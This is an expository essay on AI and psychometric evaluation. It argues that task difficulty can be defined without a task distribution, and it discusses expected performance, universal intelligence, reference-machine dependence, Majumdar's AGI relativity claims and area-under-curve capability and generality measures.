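# Defining task difficulty independently of the distribution of tasks

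## Why no system can be required to solve every instance of a task

Psychologists, biologists and AI developers sum up their tests of people, animals and computer programs in sentences like "it can do arithmetic" or "it can find its way through a maze". But nobody can multiply every pair of numbers, because some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, and computers run out of time or memory on them too. So a claim about what a person, an animal or a machine (a "system") can do has to specify which problems it covers.

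Since no system can be required to solve every instance of a task, test designers have two main ways to define success. They can state which problems the system is likely to meet and how often, or they can order the problems from easy to hard and state how far up the order the system succeeds. The second option is separate from the first only if someone can say how hard a problem is without first saying how common it is, and it is less obvious than it looks that anyone can.

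### Tasks, instances and performance

A task is a kind of problem with a rule for judging success. Multiplying two whole numbers is a task, and the usual rule is that every digit of the answer must be right. An instance is one particular problem of the task, such as 17 × 23. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) defines a task $M$ as a function that takes some parameters and returns exactly one instance, $\mu = M(x_1, \dots, x_n)$. For multiplication, the parameters are the two numbers. For a maze, Burden's example, they are the width, height, wall layout and goal position.

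A system $\pi$ produces a response to the instance, and $R(\pi,\mu)$ is the score for that response, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The score can differ from one try to the next, because people make mistakes when they are tired and a language model such as ChatGPT usually picks its words partly at random. Burden therefore defines performance as the average score over tries, $\psi(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$. A child who gets 17 × 23 right nine times in ten has a performance of 0.9 on that instance. This does not yet measure the child's performance on multiplication as a whole.

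We can move from the instance to the task by adding a task distribution and a difficulty function. The task distribution gives the probability of each instance. The difficulty function, $h$, gives each instance a number for how hard it is. For multiplication, a rough but usable $h$ is the number of digits in the longer of the two numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of where language models go wrong in algebra, uses this measure for one of its nine scales, with problems that start at 3 × 2, go through 2, 4, 6 and 8 digits, and end with a product of two 15-digit numbers. Length should matter because the school method takes $n^2$ single-digit products, plus carrying, to multiply two $n$-digit numbers, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work.

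*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015), a paper on testing humans, animals and machines within one framework, points out that difficulty makes no sense until someone sets a tolerance for what counts as success. If we accept any product within 1% of the true one, two 1,000-digit numbers are easy to multiply, because we can multiply the first four digits of each and add the right number of zeros. Getting every digit right takes a million single-digit products by long multiplication.

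### Every system runs out somewhere

There are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers to multiply, with no limit on their length. A person using the school method, at one single-digit product per second, would need about 30,000 years to multiply a pair of million-digit numbers. A laptop can multiply that pair easily but fails on some longer pair.

Current AI models show the same pattern at lengths that testers can reach. *Sketchpad* (2026), which presents a small model built for exact arithmetic, also reports large models' results on 20 problems at each length. On products of 20-digit numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got all 20 right, while Mistral-Large-4 got 7 and GLM-5.3 got 2. On sums of 1,000-digit numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 17, Gemini 4 Argon got 9, and Mistral-Large-4, GLM-5.3 and two others got none. With only 20 problems, chance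 could easily explain the gap between 19 and 17, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 19 and 9. The multiplication tests stopped at 20-digit numbers, so they don't show the length at which the best three models fail. There must be such a length, since a model can only write so much before it has to stop.

Where that point lies depends on how much computation the tester allows. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models did very poorly on multiplication when they answered directly. Scores improved only when models could write out long workings, which took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for a single calculation. Newer models may need fewer tokens, but a claim that a model "can multiply" still holds only for a given token limit.

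One could object that the school method works for every pair, so a program that implements it must solve every instance. The best evidence I would accept for this is a learned program.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network with 321 parameters that trained only on numbers of up to 6 bits and then multiplied correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits. It has as strong a claim as any learned system to being able to multiply. But it took 67 steps for 64-bit numbers and 4,106 steps for 4,096-bit numbers, and the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the length. The procedure may well be correct at every length, but no machine can carry it out for all of them, because long enough numbers will exceed any fixed limit on steps or memory.

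Requiring a system to solve some percentage of all instances does not help either. If a task has infinitely many instances and the system solves finitely many, the percentage is 0, which *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) calls "a useless metric". If only instances up to a certain length are counted, the same system's percentage depends on that cut-off. For example, a system that multiplies every pair of numbers up to 20 digits long and fails on everything longer solves all $10^{40}$ pairs within that length. It solves only 1% of the $10^{42}$ pairs of up to 21 digits, and one in ten billion of the pairs of up to 25 digits.

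### Tasks that no program solves on every instance

Systems fail at some multiplication problems because they run out of time or memory, but for some tasks, no program gets every instance right even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. An instance consists of a program and an input, and the task is to determine whether the program ever stops when run on that input.

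Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H predicts that it stops, D loops forever; if H predicts that it runs forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so no such H can exist.

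Many instances are still easy. A program that prints one word and contains no loops will stop, and a program whose only line is "go back to the start of this line" will run forever. Programmers judge cases like these every day when they hunt for infinite loops, and some are much better at it than others. That no one could judge every case correctly is no reason to say they lack the skill.

### Three readings of "can do"

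That leaves three things that "the system can do this task" might mean:

- It solves every instance.
- It solves most of the instances that are likely to arise.
- It solves every instance up to some difficulty.

A system cannot be required to solve every instance of a task, because no finite system can multiply every pair of integers and no program can decide every instance of the halting problem. Every multiplier would fail such a requirement, so it could not be used to distinguish good multipliers from bad ones.

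Requiring a system to solve most of the instances likely to arise means specifying a task distribution and a pass mark. The usual score is expected performance, which is average success weighted by each instance's probability. The choice of distribution can determine whether a system passes. For example, a system that multiplies correctly only up to 20 digits makes no mistakes at a shop till, where prices and quantities are short, but is useless in encryption software, which routinely multiplies numbers hundreds of digits long.

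Infinitely many instances cannot all have the same probability, as Hernández-Orallo (2018) notes in *I.G*, so we cannot avoid the choice by treating them all alike. If every pair of numbers had the same probability, the total would be zero if that probability were zero and infinite if it were larger, but probabilities must add up to 1. So any distribution over all pairs has to favour some of them. For any such distribution, there is also some length beyond which all the remaining pairs together have a probability below one in a million, or any other positive figure. A distribution over infinitely many instances therefore puts a soft limit on length, whether or not its designer intended one.

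Requiring a system to solve every instance up to some difficulty means choosing a difficulty function and a level on it. This is appealing because it rules out systems that solve hard instances but fail easier ones. Burden asks what we should make of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, if it could beat a world champion and then lose to an amateur. Its average over games might be high, but most people would hesitate to call it good at chess, because they expect anyone who wins the hard games to win the easy ones.

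Such gaps occur in arithmetic. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), summarizing earlier experiments, reports that small changes to the numbers can turn a language model's right answer into a wrong one, even with the randomness in its output switched off. Nobody can check every case, because there are $10^{40}$ pairs of numbers of up to 20 digits. In practice, testers sample instances at each difficulty level and plot average success against difficulty, which gives a characteristic curve. This weakens the requirement from solving every instance to solving nearly every instance in the sample.

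A fixed benchmark, meaning a published list of test problems, still depends on a distribution. Whoever chooses a list of 500 items gives each one a weight of 1 in 500 and every other instance of the task a weight of zero. In his 2015 paper Hernández-Orallo also observes that a lookup table, which simply stores the answers, can handle any small set of instances. This holds even for the halting problem, because each instance has a one-word answer that a program can simply print. He therefore ties the difficulty of an instance to the task it belongs to. "30+0" is an easy case of addition because general methods of adding solve it with little work, not because someone could store the answer 30.

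*Beyond Accuracy* replaces the fixed list of test problems with a generator, so testing longer numbers only requires changing one integer in a script. This addresses memorisation and tests that have become too easy, but someone still has to choose how long the numbers should be.

### What changes when the claim covers many tasks

The problem is worse for general systems. "It can do arithmetic, translation and chess" makes three claims, and each needs its own limit. Tasks can also be combined, as in Burden's example of solving an equation through a poem in Latin, and nobody can list all such combinations in advance, let alone test them.

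Scores of 75% in a multiplication test and 75% in a chess test show that a system is equally good at both only if the tests were equally hard. In *Sketchpad*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 50 of the 100 sums (50%) and 99 of the 120 products (82.5%). The gap arose because the sums ran to 1,000 digits and the products had at most 20, so it doesn't show that the model is better at multiplying than at adding. Hernández-Orallo wrote in 2015 that combining results from different tasks becomes meaningful only when the difficulties are similar.

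*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) extends this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which often means a machine that can solve any problem. Taken literally, "any problem" includes instances of the halting problem, and no algorithm can guarantee success on every instance. If someone narrows the class of problems until success becomes possible, the content of the claim lies entirely in that narrowing. Both points seem right. Majumdar also concludes that there is no notion of AGI independent of a distribution, but his argument for this is weaker than it sounds, because his framework defines an agent's performance by its results on tasks drawn from a stated distribution. "Every problem up to difficulty 10" also narrows the class, without specifying how often any problem occurs. Whether anyone can supply such a difficulty scale is a separate question, and it is harder to answer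 across many tasks than within multiplication.

### Rare instances and hard instances

An unusual problem isn't necessarily difficult, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because tests often contain problems that are both. For example, a child can multiply a random 40-digit number by 1 just by copying it, even though almost certainly nobody has ever written that number down. If eight billion people had each written out a million different 40-digit numbers, they would have covered only about one in $10^{24}$ of them. Common problems can also be difficult. Banks, importers and holidaymakers regularly need to forecast next month's exchange rate between the euro and the dollar, and even professionals often get it wrong.

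A task's probability cannot measure its difficulty. Suppose a computer picks two numbers to multiply, each uniformly at random from all numbers with up to 40 digits. Then 17 × 23, a 40-digit number times 1, and a product of two dense 40-digit numbers all have the same probability, $10^{-80}$, but they take different amounts of work.

A difficulty function is independent of the distribution if it gives an instance the same difficulty however often that instance occurs. Formally, $h_p(\mu) = h_q(\mu)$ for every instance $\mu$ and every pair of distributions $p$ and $q$, where $h_p(\mu)$ is the difficulty of $\mu$ when the task distribution is $p$. Measuring a number's difficulty by its digit count meets this condition, since 17 always has two digits. Grading a question as "harder than 80% of the questions in this exam" does not, because adding a hundred harder questions to the exam lowers the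 question's grade even though the question is unchanged.

Defining difficulty independently of the task distribution is useful when the mix of problems changes. The earlier system, which multiplies perfectly up to 20 digits and not at all beyond, scores 50% on an exam where half the problems are longer than that and 90% on an exam where one in ten is longer. Its limit is 20 digits on both exams. Burden requires a measure of capability to stay the same in this way when the distribution of difficulty changes. Burden and Hernández-Orallo give the extreme case of adding endless unsolvable instances to the test, which lowers the average score but leaves the limit unchanged.

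A difficulty function can be independent of the task distribution and still measure difficulty poorly. If the difficulty of a multiplication is the number of digits in the longer number, then multiplying a 40-digit number by 1 counts as being as hard as multiplying two 40-digit numbers, though it is much easier. Counting single-digit products is a better measure, since it gives 40 for the first problem and 1,600 for the second, but it still overstates the difficulty of the first, which only requires copying the number.

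A measure of difficulty based on systems' performance can also depend on how often tasks occur, because systems may have practised the common ones. People who have drilled 12 × 12 at school know it at once but have to work out 13 × 14, though both take four single-digit products. Drilling improves their performance on 12 × 12 without changing the number of products. If difficulty were measured by how many people get the answer right, 12 × 12 would count as easier, partly because teachers set it more often.

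## Specifying the distribution of tasks a system is expected to face

A shopkeeper who is choosing software for her till has no interest in 40-digit numbers. She wants to know how often it will get a customer's bill wrong, which depends on what her customers buy. Expected performance, the probability-weighted average of success, answers questions of this kind:

$$\Psi(\pi,p)=\sum_{\mu}p(\mu)\,\psi(\pi,\mu)$$

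Here $p$ is the task distribution and $\psi(\pi,\mu)$ is, as before, the average score of system $\pi$ on instance $\mu$. Suppose nine bills in ten have at most ten items and the software gets all of these right, but it gets 70% of the longer ones right. Its expected performance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97, so she should expect about three wrong bills in a hundred.

If the old till kept records, she can find this out by drawing 1,000 past bills at random and running the new software on them. If it gets 970 right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.97\times0.03/1000}$, or about half a percentage point, so the true figure very probably lies between 96% and 98%. She doesn't have to write down the probability of every possible bill or have a theory of what makes a bill hard to add up. This method is hard to improve on as long as next year's customers shop like last year's.

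### How the mix of problems can reverse a ranking

Problems arise when the mix of instances changes or is unknown. Suppose system X solves 95% of short instances and 10% of long ones, while system Y solves 60% of both. If $s$ is the share of short instances, X scores $10 + 85s$ percent overall and Y always scores 60 percent.

| Share of short instances | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 60% |
| 59% | 60% | 60% |
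| 20% | 27% | 60% |

X leads by 18 points in the top row and trails by 33 in the bottom row, though neither system has changed. We can't say which is better without specifying how many instances will be long.

A reversal like this is possible whenever each system beats the other on at least one instance, because a tester can put nearly all the weight on either of those instances. The ranking holds under every distribution only if one system does at least as well as the other on every instance.

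Changing the mix of tasks can also raise a system's score when its ability hasn't changed. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI agent that has to find its way to a reward and succeeds in half of 100 trials. A tester then adds 1,000 trials in which the reward is directly in front of the agent. If the agent succeeds in all of those, its score rises to 1,050 out of 1,100, or about 95%.

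Reporting a separate score for each category helps, but Burnell and colleagues point out that each score still depends on which instances the category contains. X's 95% on short instances is an average over a particular mix of them, and a tester who chose harder short instances would get a lower figure. Human test scores have the same weakness. Hernández-Orallo (2019) notes in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that an IQ score depends on the distribution of tasks in the test.

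We can determine the mix of tasks a till will face from the shop's records. No such records exist for claims about a system's general ability, so several researchers have looked for a single distribution that could serve every purpose.

### Giving every problem equal weight

When every possible search problem has equal weight, which looks like the fairest choice, all search algorithms have the same average performance. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* for algorithms that examine points with hidden values one at a time, trying to find a good value quickly. Each possible assignment of values to points is a separate problem, and whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems it loses on another.

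A small case shows why. Three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and an algorithm may open two of them and wins if it finds a 1. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. The first box the algorithm opens holds a 1 in four of them, and the second holds a 1 in two of the other four. So every algorithm wins in six cases out of eight, provided it doesn't open the same box twice. No rule for picking the second box can improve on this, because the contents of the first box carry no information about the others, and the general proof relies on the same fact.

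The theorem therefore assumes a world in which experience doesn't help with new problems. Hernández-Orallo describes this as treating every possible output of a problem as equally likely, and notes that it would make general intelligence impossible, since no method could be better on average than any other. In arithmetic, it means giving equal weight to every way of filling in a multiplication table, including the real one. A pupil who memorised half of a table chosen this way would have learned nothing about the other half, whereas in the real table she can get 7 × 8 by adding 7 to 7 × 7. Hardly any of the other tables have patterns she could use. A counting argument shows that fewer than one in a thousand can be described in a way that saves more than ten bits over writing the whole table out.

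A calculator is better at multiplying than a random guesser, and Wolpert and Macready's theorem doesn't imply otherwise. The theorem puts equal weights on all possible rules, but a multiplication test has only one rule. Once that rule is fixed, a tester can give equal weight to all pairs of numbers up to 20 digits, and the calculator wins easily. The theorem does rule out a system that learns or searches better than others when literally anything might be true. I think that is a good reason to reject equal weights on rules, but not to reject the idea of general ability.

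### Giving more weight to environments with short descriptions

If equal weights make learning pointless, the weights have to favour problems with some regularity in them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built a measure of intelligence on this idea. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chess becomes an environment that pays out for winning, and a multiplication test becomes one that pays out for correct products. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. The agent's universal intelligence is

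$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ contains every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. This is expected performance again, with the distribution supplied by a formula in place of a shop's records.

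Legg and Hutter justify the formula by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. As an example, they ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k$ from 1 to 4, and 58 for $k=5$. A test that rewarded 58 as often as 10 would give no advantage to people who look for simple patterns, and finding simple patterns is a large part of what we mean by intelligence.

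The measure gives some sensible results. Deep Blue was superb at chess but could do nothing else, and chess is one environment with a small weight, so its universal intelligence is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought so far, takes the best one nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. The learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it gets some reward in a huge number of simple environments.

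The weights depend on the complexity of the environment, which is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Describing it takes a long program, but succeeding in it takes no skill. They suggest that a problem is hard when its simplest good solution is complex, an idea that later work turned into a measure of difficulty. They deliberately leave this idea out of their weights because Occam's razor applies to explanations of how the world works, and an agent has to form those before it knows which parts of the world matter for its reward.

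No one can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every input. Legg and Hutter therefore propose approximating it by generating random programs, using them as environments and weighting the scores by program length. A deeper problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language.

### How the choice of language changes the score

To define $K$, Legg and Hutter must choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes $K$ by a limited amount, because a translator program lets one machine run programs written for the other. No description needs to grow by more than the translator's length, however long the description is.

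A difference of 100 bits is negligible when measuring the complexity of a long text, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machine is simple, and they found that the ranking of their example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

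Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, asked how bad the effect could get with an unlucky or deliberately bad choice of machine. One of their constructions uses an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is the maximum forever, and another leads to "hell", where it is zero forever. They give this environment 99.9% of the weight and share the remaining 0.1% among all environments in the original proportions. Every computable environment still has some weight, as the definition requires. Yet an agent's intelligence score now depends almost entirely on its first action. Any agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001.

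Leike and Hutter use a similar trick against AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible universal intelligence when it shares a reference machine with the test. AIXI chooses its actions by weighing all the environments it might be in. Leike and Hutter give it a machine on which the most likely environment punishes any departure from some fixed behaviour with zero reward for ever. The agent never learns that the punishment wouldn't happen, because testing it would risk losing all future reward, so it sticks to the behaviour unless it already expects very little reward from doing so. If the behaviour is a bad one, AIXI's score under the original machine can be made arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any behaviour that a program can carry out, including doing nothing, scores very close to the maximum under some choice of weights.

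Nobody would choose these machines in good faith, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, so the results don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real systems in opposite orders. But it is hard to find a rule that excludes the bad machines. Requiring short translators to and from some standard machine doesn't exclude them. A machine that punishes disobedience in this way can run the standard machine's programs with about ten extra bits, if the threat works whenever the expected reward is at least one in a thousand. The translator in the other direction can also be short, because it mainly has to describe the standard machine and the enforced behaviour, which may be as simple as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter also observe that the rule leaves someone to choose the standard machine. They recount Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to derive a natural machine from how easily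 machines simulate one another, which failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

Reweighting could not have reversed the ranking of X and Y if one system had been at least as good as the other in every environment. Leike and Hutter also prove that, when the class includes all computable environments and two agents' results differ somewhere, neither agent is at least as good as the other everywhere. Suppose agent A beats agent B in some environment. Then there is another environment that leads both agents to a point where they act differently, and from then on gives the maximum reward for B's action and none for A's. If nearly all the weight is on that environment, B has the higher universal intelligence. So for any two agents whose results differ in some environment, there are permitted weights that put either one ahead. Legg and Hutter's formula does supply a distribution,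 but choosing its reference machine is also choosing a distribution, in a way that fewer people will notice.

### When the average approaches the worst case

Computer scientists call the distribution with weights of the form $2^{-K}$ the universal distribution. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that an algorithm's average running time under this distribution is of the same order of magnitude as its longest running time on inputs of the same length. This property also makes the distribution an odd basis for averages.

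Their example is Quicksort, a popular method for sorting lists. Simple versions of it take time proportional to $n\log n$ on average for a randomly shuffled list of $n$ items, but typically take time proportional to $n^2$ if the list is already sorted or nearly so. For 1,000 items, $n\log_2 n$ is about 10,000 and $n^2$ is a million. If all orders of the list are equally likely, sorted lists almost never come up and the average stays low. But the universal distribution gives sorted lists a lot of weight because they have very short descriptions, such as "the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in order", and the average rises to the order of $n^2$.

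The proof extends this to every algorithm that always finishes. Let $T(n)$ be the longest time the algorithm takes on any input of length $n$. A program can find an input that takes this long by running the algorithm on every input of length $n$ and keeping the first one that takes the longest. Since the same program works for every $n$, the slow input has a short description relative to its length, and it receives at least a fixed fraction $1/c$ of all the weight at that length. The average running time is therefore at least $T(n)/c$, and it can't exceed $T(n)$.

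The constant $c$ can be enormous. It grows exponentially with the length of the program that picks out the slow inputs, so a 100-bit program would guarantee the slow input only about one part in $10^{30}$ of the weight. For lists of a practical size, the average could be far below the worst case, because "the same order of magnitude" describes how both grow with $n$. Li and Vitanyi still consider the universal distribution a better guide to practice than equal weights, because real inputs come from processes that a computer could simulate, and these tend to produce regular inputs. Since nobody can compute $K$, the later paper *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) counted only programs that run within a time limit. It showed that, if certain computing problems are as hard as most experts believe, the resulting distribution plays the same universal role among distributions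 that a fast program can sample from.

The same argument applies to mistakes as well as slowness. Suppose a multiplication program gets one pair of numbers wrong at each length. If all pairs of 20-digit numbers have equal weight, its error rate is around one in $10^{40}$, and the rate shrinks further as the numbers get longer. Under the universal distribution, the error rate doesn't shrink to zero, because "the first pair of this length that the program gets wrong" is a short description, so that pair keeps a fixed share of the weight at every length. An average that one easily described failure can lower this much is a strange summary of how well a program multiplies.

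The worst-case running time $T(n)$ does not depend on a distribution of inputs. It is the longest time an algorithm takes on any input of length $n$. Computer scientists have made statements of this form for decades without saying how often any input occurs, which is a reason to doubt claims that ability in general can't be described in the same way.

### The argument that generality depends on the distribution

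Majumdar made such a claim in January 2026. He defines AGI by nine conditions, each relative to a stated set of tasks, a distribution, a way of scoring and a budget of resources. The condition that matters most for his argument is breadth, which in the notation used here is

$$P_{\mu\sim p}\big(\psi(\pi,\mu)\ge\theta\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

For example, with $\theta = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the system must score at least 0.9 on tasks whose total probability is at least 95%. The other conditions include learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks and making good use of tools.

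His relativity theorem is that a system can meet this definition under one distribution and fail it under another. To prove it, he picks one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and sets the thresholds between the two scores. The system then meets the conditions if the distribution always delivers the first task and fails them if it always delivers the second. This argument doesn't fully cover all nine conditions, since doing one task well doesn't show that a system learns from earlier tasks. But it is correct for breadth. The multiplier described earlier, which never fails on numbers of up to 20 digits and always fails on longer ones, passes if all the problems are short and fails if they are all long.

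Majumdar's definition of generality includes a distribution of tasks, so changing the distribution can change how general a system is by that definition. Similarly, a car's average speed depends on the route, but the car still has a top speed. To show that every notion of generality depends on the distribution, he would have to consider notions that don't mention one.

His fragility theorem concerns small changes. He measures the size of a change by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tasks. Suppose the system fails on at least one task, $\mu_{\text{bad}}$. Mix a little of that task into the original distribution:

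$$q=(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,\delta_{\mu_{\text{bad}}}$$

where $\delta_{\mu_{\text{bad}}}$ stands for the distribution that always delivers the bad task. The new distribution is at most $\eta$ away from the old one, and the system now fails with probability at least $\eta$. If $\eta$ is larger than the tolerated failure rate $\delta$, the breadth condition no longer holds.

That much is correct, but Majumdar also concludes that "arbitrarily small" shifts can destroy generality. The proof doesn't support this, because it requires a shift larger than the tolerance $\delta$. With a tolerance of 5%, it shows that a 6% shift can break the condition, but not that a 1% shift can. By the definition of the distance, a shift of size $\eta$ can raise the failure rate by at most $\eta$, so under the same tolerance, a system that fails 3% of the time passes under every distribution less than 2 percentage points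 away. An arbitrarily small shift can break the condition only for a system whose failure rate already equals the tolerance. When the tolerance is zero, this includes every system with no failures. His theorem on robustness to altered tasks has the same error, because one step of the proof requires $1\le 1-\delta$, which holds only when the tolerance is zero.

Even so, a system that only just passes may well fail after a minor change in how people use it, and testers rarely know the true mix of tasks to within 2 percentage points. This is a reason to leave a margin, but a margin would be useless if every system were as fragile as Majumdar says.

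He also shows that, for a finite set of tasks, a system's lowest expected performance over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, and a distribution that always delivers the worst task reaches that number. He takes this to mean that no one can define AGI as passing some mark under every distribution without restricting which distributions count.

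The result also offers a way to avoid choosing a distribution. If a system solves every task in a set, it has a perfect score under every distribution over that set. A limit on difficulty defines such a set, and so provides the restriction that Majumdar asks for.

Majumdar briefly considers worst-case requirements and sets them aside. He objects that they are impossible or empty for broad sets of tasks, and that adding a single very hard task would lower the overall result to the system's result on that task. Both objections hold for a set with no limit on difficulty. If there is a limit, adding an impossible task above it changes nothing. A task added below the limit would count against a system that failed it, as it should if the difficulty scale is sound.

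His objection has some force when testers settle for a high success rate at each level of difficulty. If a system fails one in fifty problems at level 8, the tester still has to say how they picked the fifty. That again means specifying a distribution, though only over problems of the same difficulty.

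## Ordering instances by difficulty and measuring how far a system gets

A pocket calculator fails on any number too long for its display, but people still think of it as a general tool for multiplying. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would seem much less general, because it would fail on some numbers of every length. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, use this comparison to argue that a system's generality depends on which problems it fails.

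A limit on difficulty describes the ordinary calculator well, but it can't describe the one with gaps. A measure that covers both has to record how far up the order of difficulty a system gets and how cleanly its successes give way to failures there. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose a separate number for each of these properties. Their method takes the difficulty function as given, whether the tester computes it from the problem or estimates it from other systems' results.

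### Characteristic curves and capability

Let $\psi(h)$ be the height of a system's characteristic curve at difficulty $h$. For the earlier multiplier with a limit of 20 digits, the curve stays at 1 until 20 and then drops to 0. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

Capability has the same symbol as expected performance, $\Psi(\pi,p)$, but its formula contains no task distribution $p$. Success is a proportion and has no unit, so capability has the same unit as difficulty, and the multiplier's capability is 20 digits.

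Capability doesn't rise when a tester adds easy trials, as in the earlier example of the agent looking for a reward. Those trials all have the same low difficulty, so if the agent already succeeded at that level, the curve doesn't change.

For a smooth S-shaped curve, a tester could instead measure capability by the point where the curve falls fastest, and generality by how steeply it falls there. Real curves are often too jagged for this, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues chose the area under the curve because it requires no assumption about the curve's shape.

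The area has to be finite, but guessing can make it infinite. Someone who guesses on a test with four options per question gets 25% right however hard the questions are, so the area grows by 0.25 with each extra unit of difficulty, without limit. In 2018, Hernández-Orallo suggested either setting a maximum difficulty or counting an instance as solved only if the system's chance of success on it reaches some threshold, such as 70%. With that threshold, the guesser solves no instances and has a capability of 0.

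### Three systems with the same capability

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. System A solves every instance up to 5 and none above it. System B solves half of the instances at every level. System C solves only the instances above 5. The area under each curve is 5, so all three have the same capability, although few people would call them equally general.

To tell them apart, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate

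$$M=\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

which is larger when the successes lie at higher difficulties. Dividing $M$ by $\Psi$ gives the average difficulty of the solved instances, with every level counting equally. This is 2.5 for A, 5 for B and 7.5 for C. When a system solves everything up to its limit and nothing beyond, the average is exactly half of its capability, as it is for A. Spread measures how far a system departs from that pattern:

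$$S=\sqrt{\Psi\left(\frac{2M}{\Psi}-\Psi\right)}=\sqrt{2M-\Psi^2}$$

Generality is $1/S$, so it is infinite when the spread is 0.

| System | $\Psi$ | $M$ | $S^2$ | Generality, $1/S$ | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything up to 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| B: half at every level | 5 | 25 | 25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C: only above 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 50 | 0.14 | −1 |

Spread is easier to understand for systems that never do better as problems get harder. Such a system can be treated as having a limit that varies from one occasion to the next and solving exactly the instances below its current limit. Then $\psi(h)$ is the probability that the limit is above $h$, capability is the average limit, and spread is the limit's standard deviation. A's limit is always 5. B behaves as if its limit were 0 half of the time and 10 the other half, so its capability and spread are both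 5. No such limit can describe C, which fails the easy instances and solves the hard ones. Its spread is about 7.1, but the standard deviation of a limit between 0 and 10 can't exceed 5.

Hernández-Orallo applied these formulas to people's average results on the C-test, in which they continue series of letters. Assuming that people solve every series below difficulty 7 and none above 14, he obtained a capability, or typical limit, of 9.86 and a spread of 2.57 around it. Some of that spread may come from differences between people. If everyone had a sharp limit but the limits differed, the group's average curve would still slope, and the group would look less general than any of its members.

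### Putting generality on a scale from −1 to +1

The size of the spread depends on the units of difficulty, so it is hard to compare between tests. Normalised generality, $\gamma$, compares it with the spread of a system that has the same capability but succeeds equally often at every level. If difficulty runs from 0 to $q$, that system has a squared spread of $\Psi(q-\Psi)$. The largest possible squared spread is twice as much, and it belongs to a system that solves only the hardest instances. This gives

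$$\gamma=1-\frac{S^2}{\Psi(q-\Psi)}$$

For A, B and C, $\Psi(q-\Psi)$ is 5 × 5 = 25, and $\gamma$ comes out at 1, 0 and −1.

The formula printed in the 2021 paper has an extra square root:

$$\gamma=-\sqrt{\frac{S^2-S^2_{\text{cnst}}}{S^2_{\text{max}}-S^2_{\text{cnst}}}}$$

Here $S^2_{\text{cnst}}$ is the squared spread of a system that is equally successful at every level, and $S^2_{\text{max}}$ is the largest possible squared spread. For A, the fraction is (0 − 25)/(50 − 25) = −1, which has no real square root. Yet the paper says $\gamma$ runs from −1 to +1 and is +1 for systems like A. Without the root, the formula has that range and simplifies to the version above, so the root is probably a misprint.

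Normalised generality also depends on where the difficulty range ends. Suppose a tester adds difficulty levels from 10 to 20, and all three systems fail everything there. Their capabilities and spreads stay the same, but $\Psi(q-\Psi)$ rises from 25 to 75. B's normalised generality rises from 0 to 0.67 and C's from −1 to 0.33. C's score is now positive even though it still fails every easy instance, because all of its successes lie in the lower half of the longer range. Normalised scores are therefore comparable only if the tests cover similar ranges.

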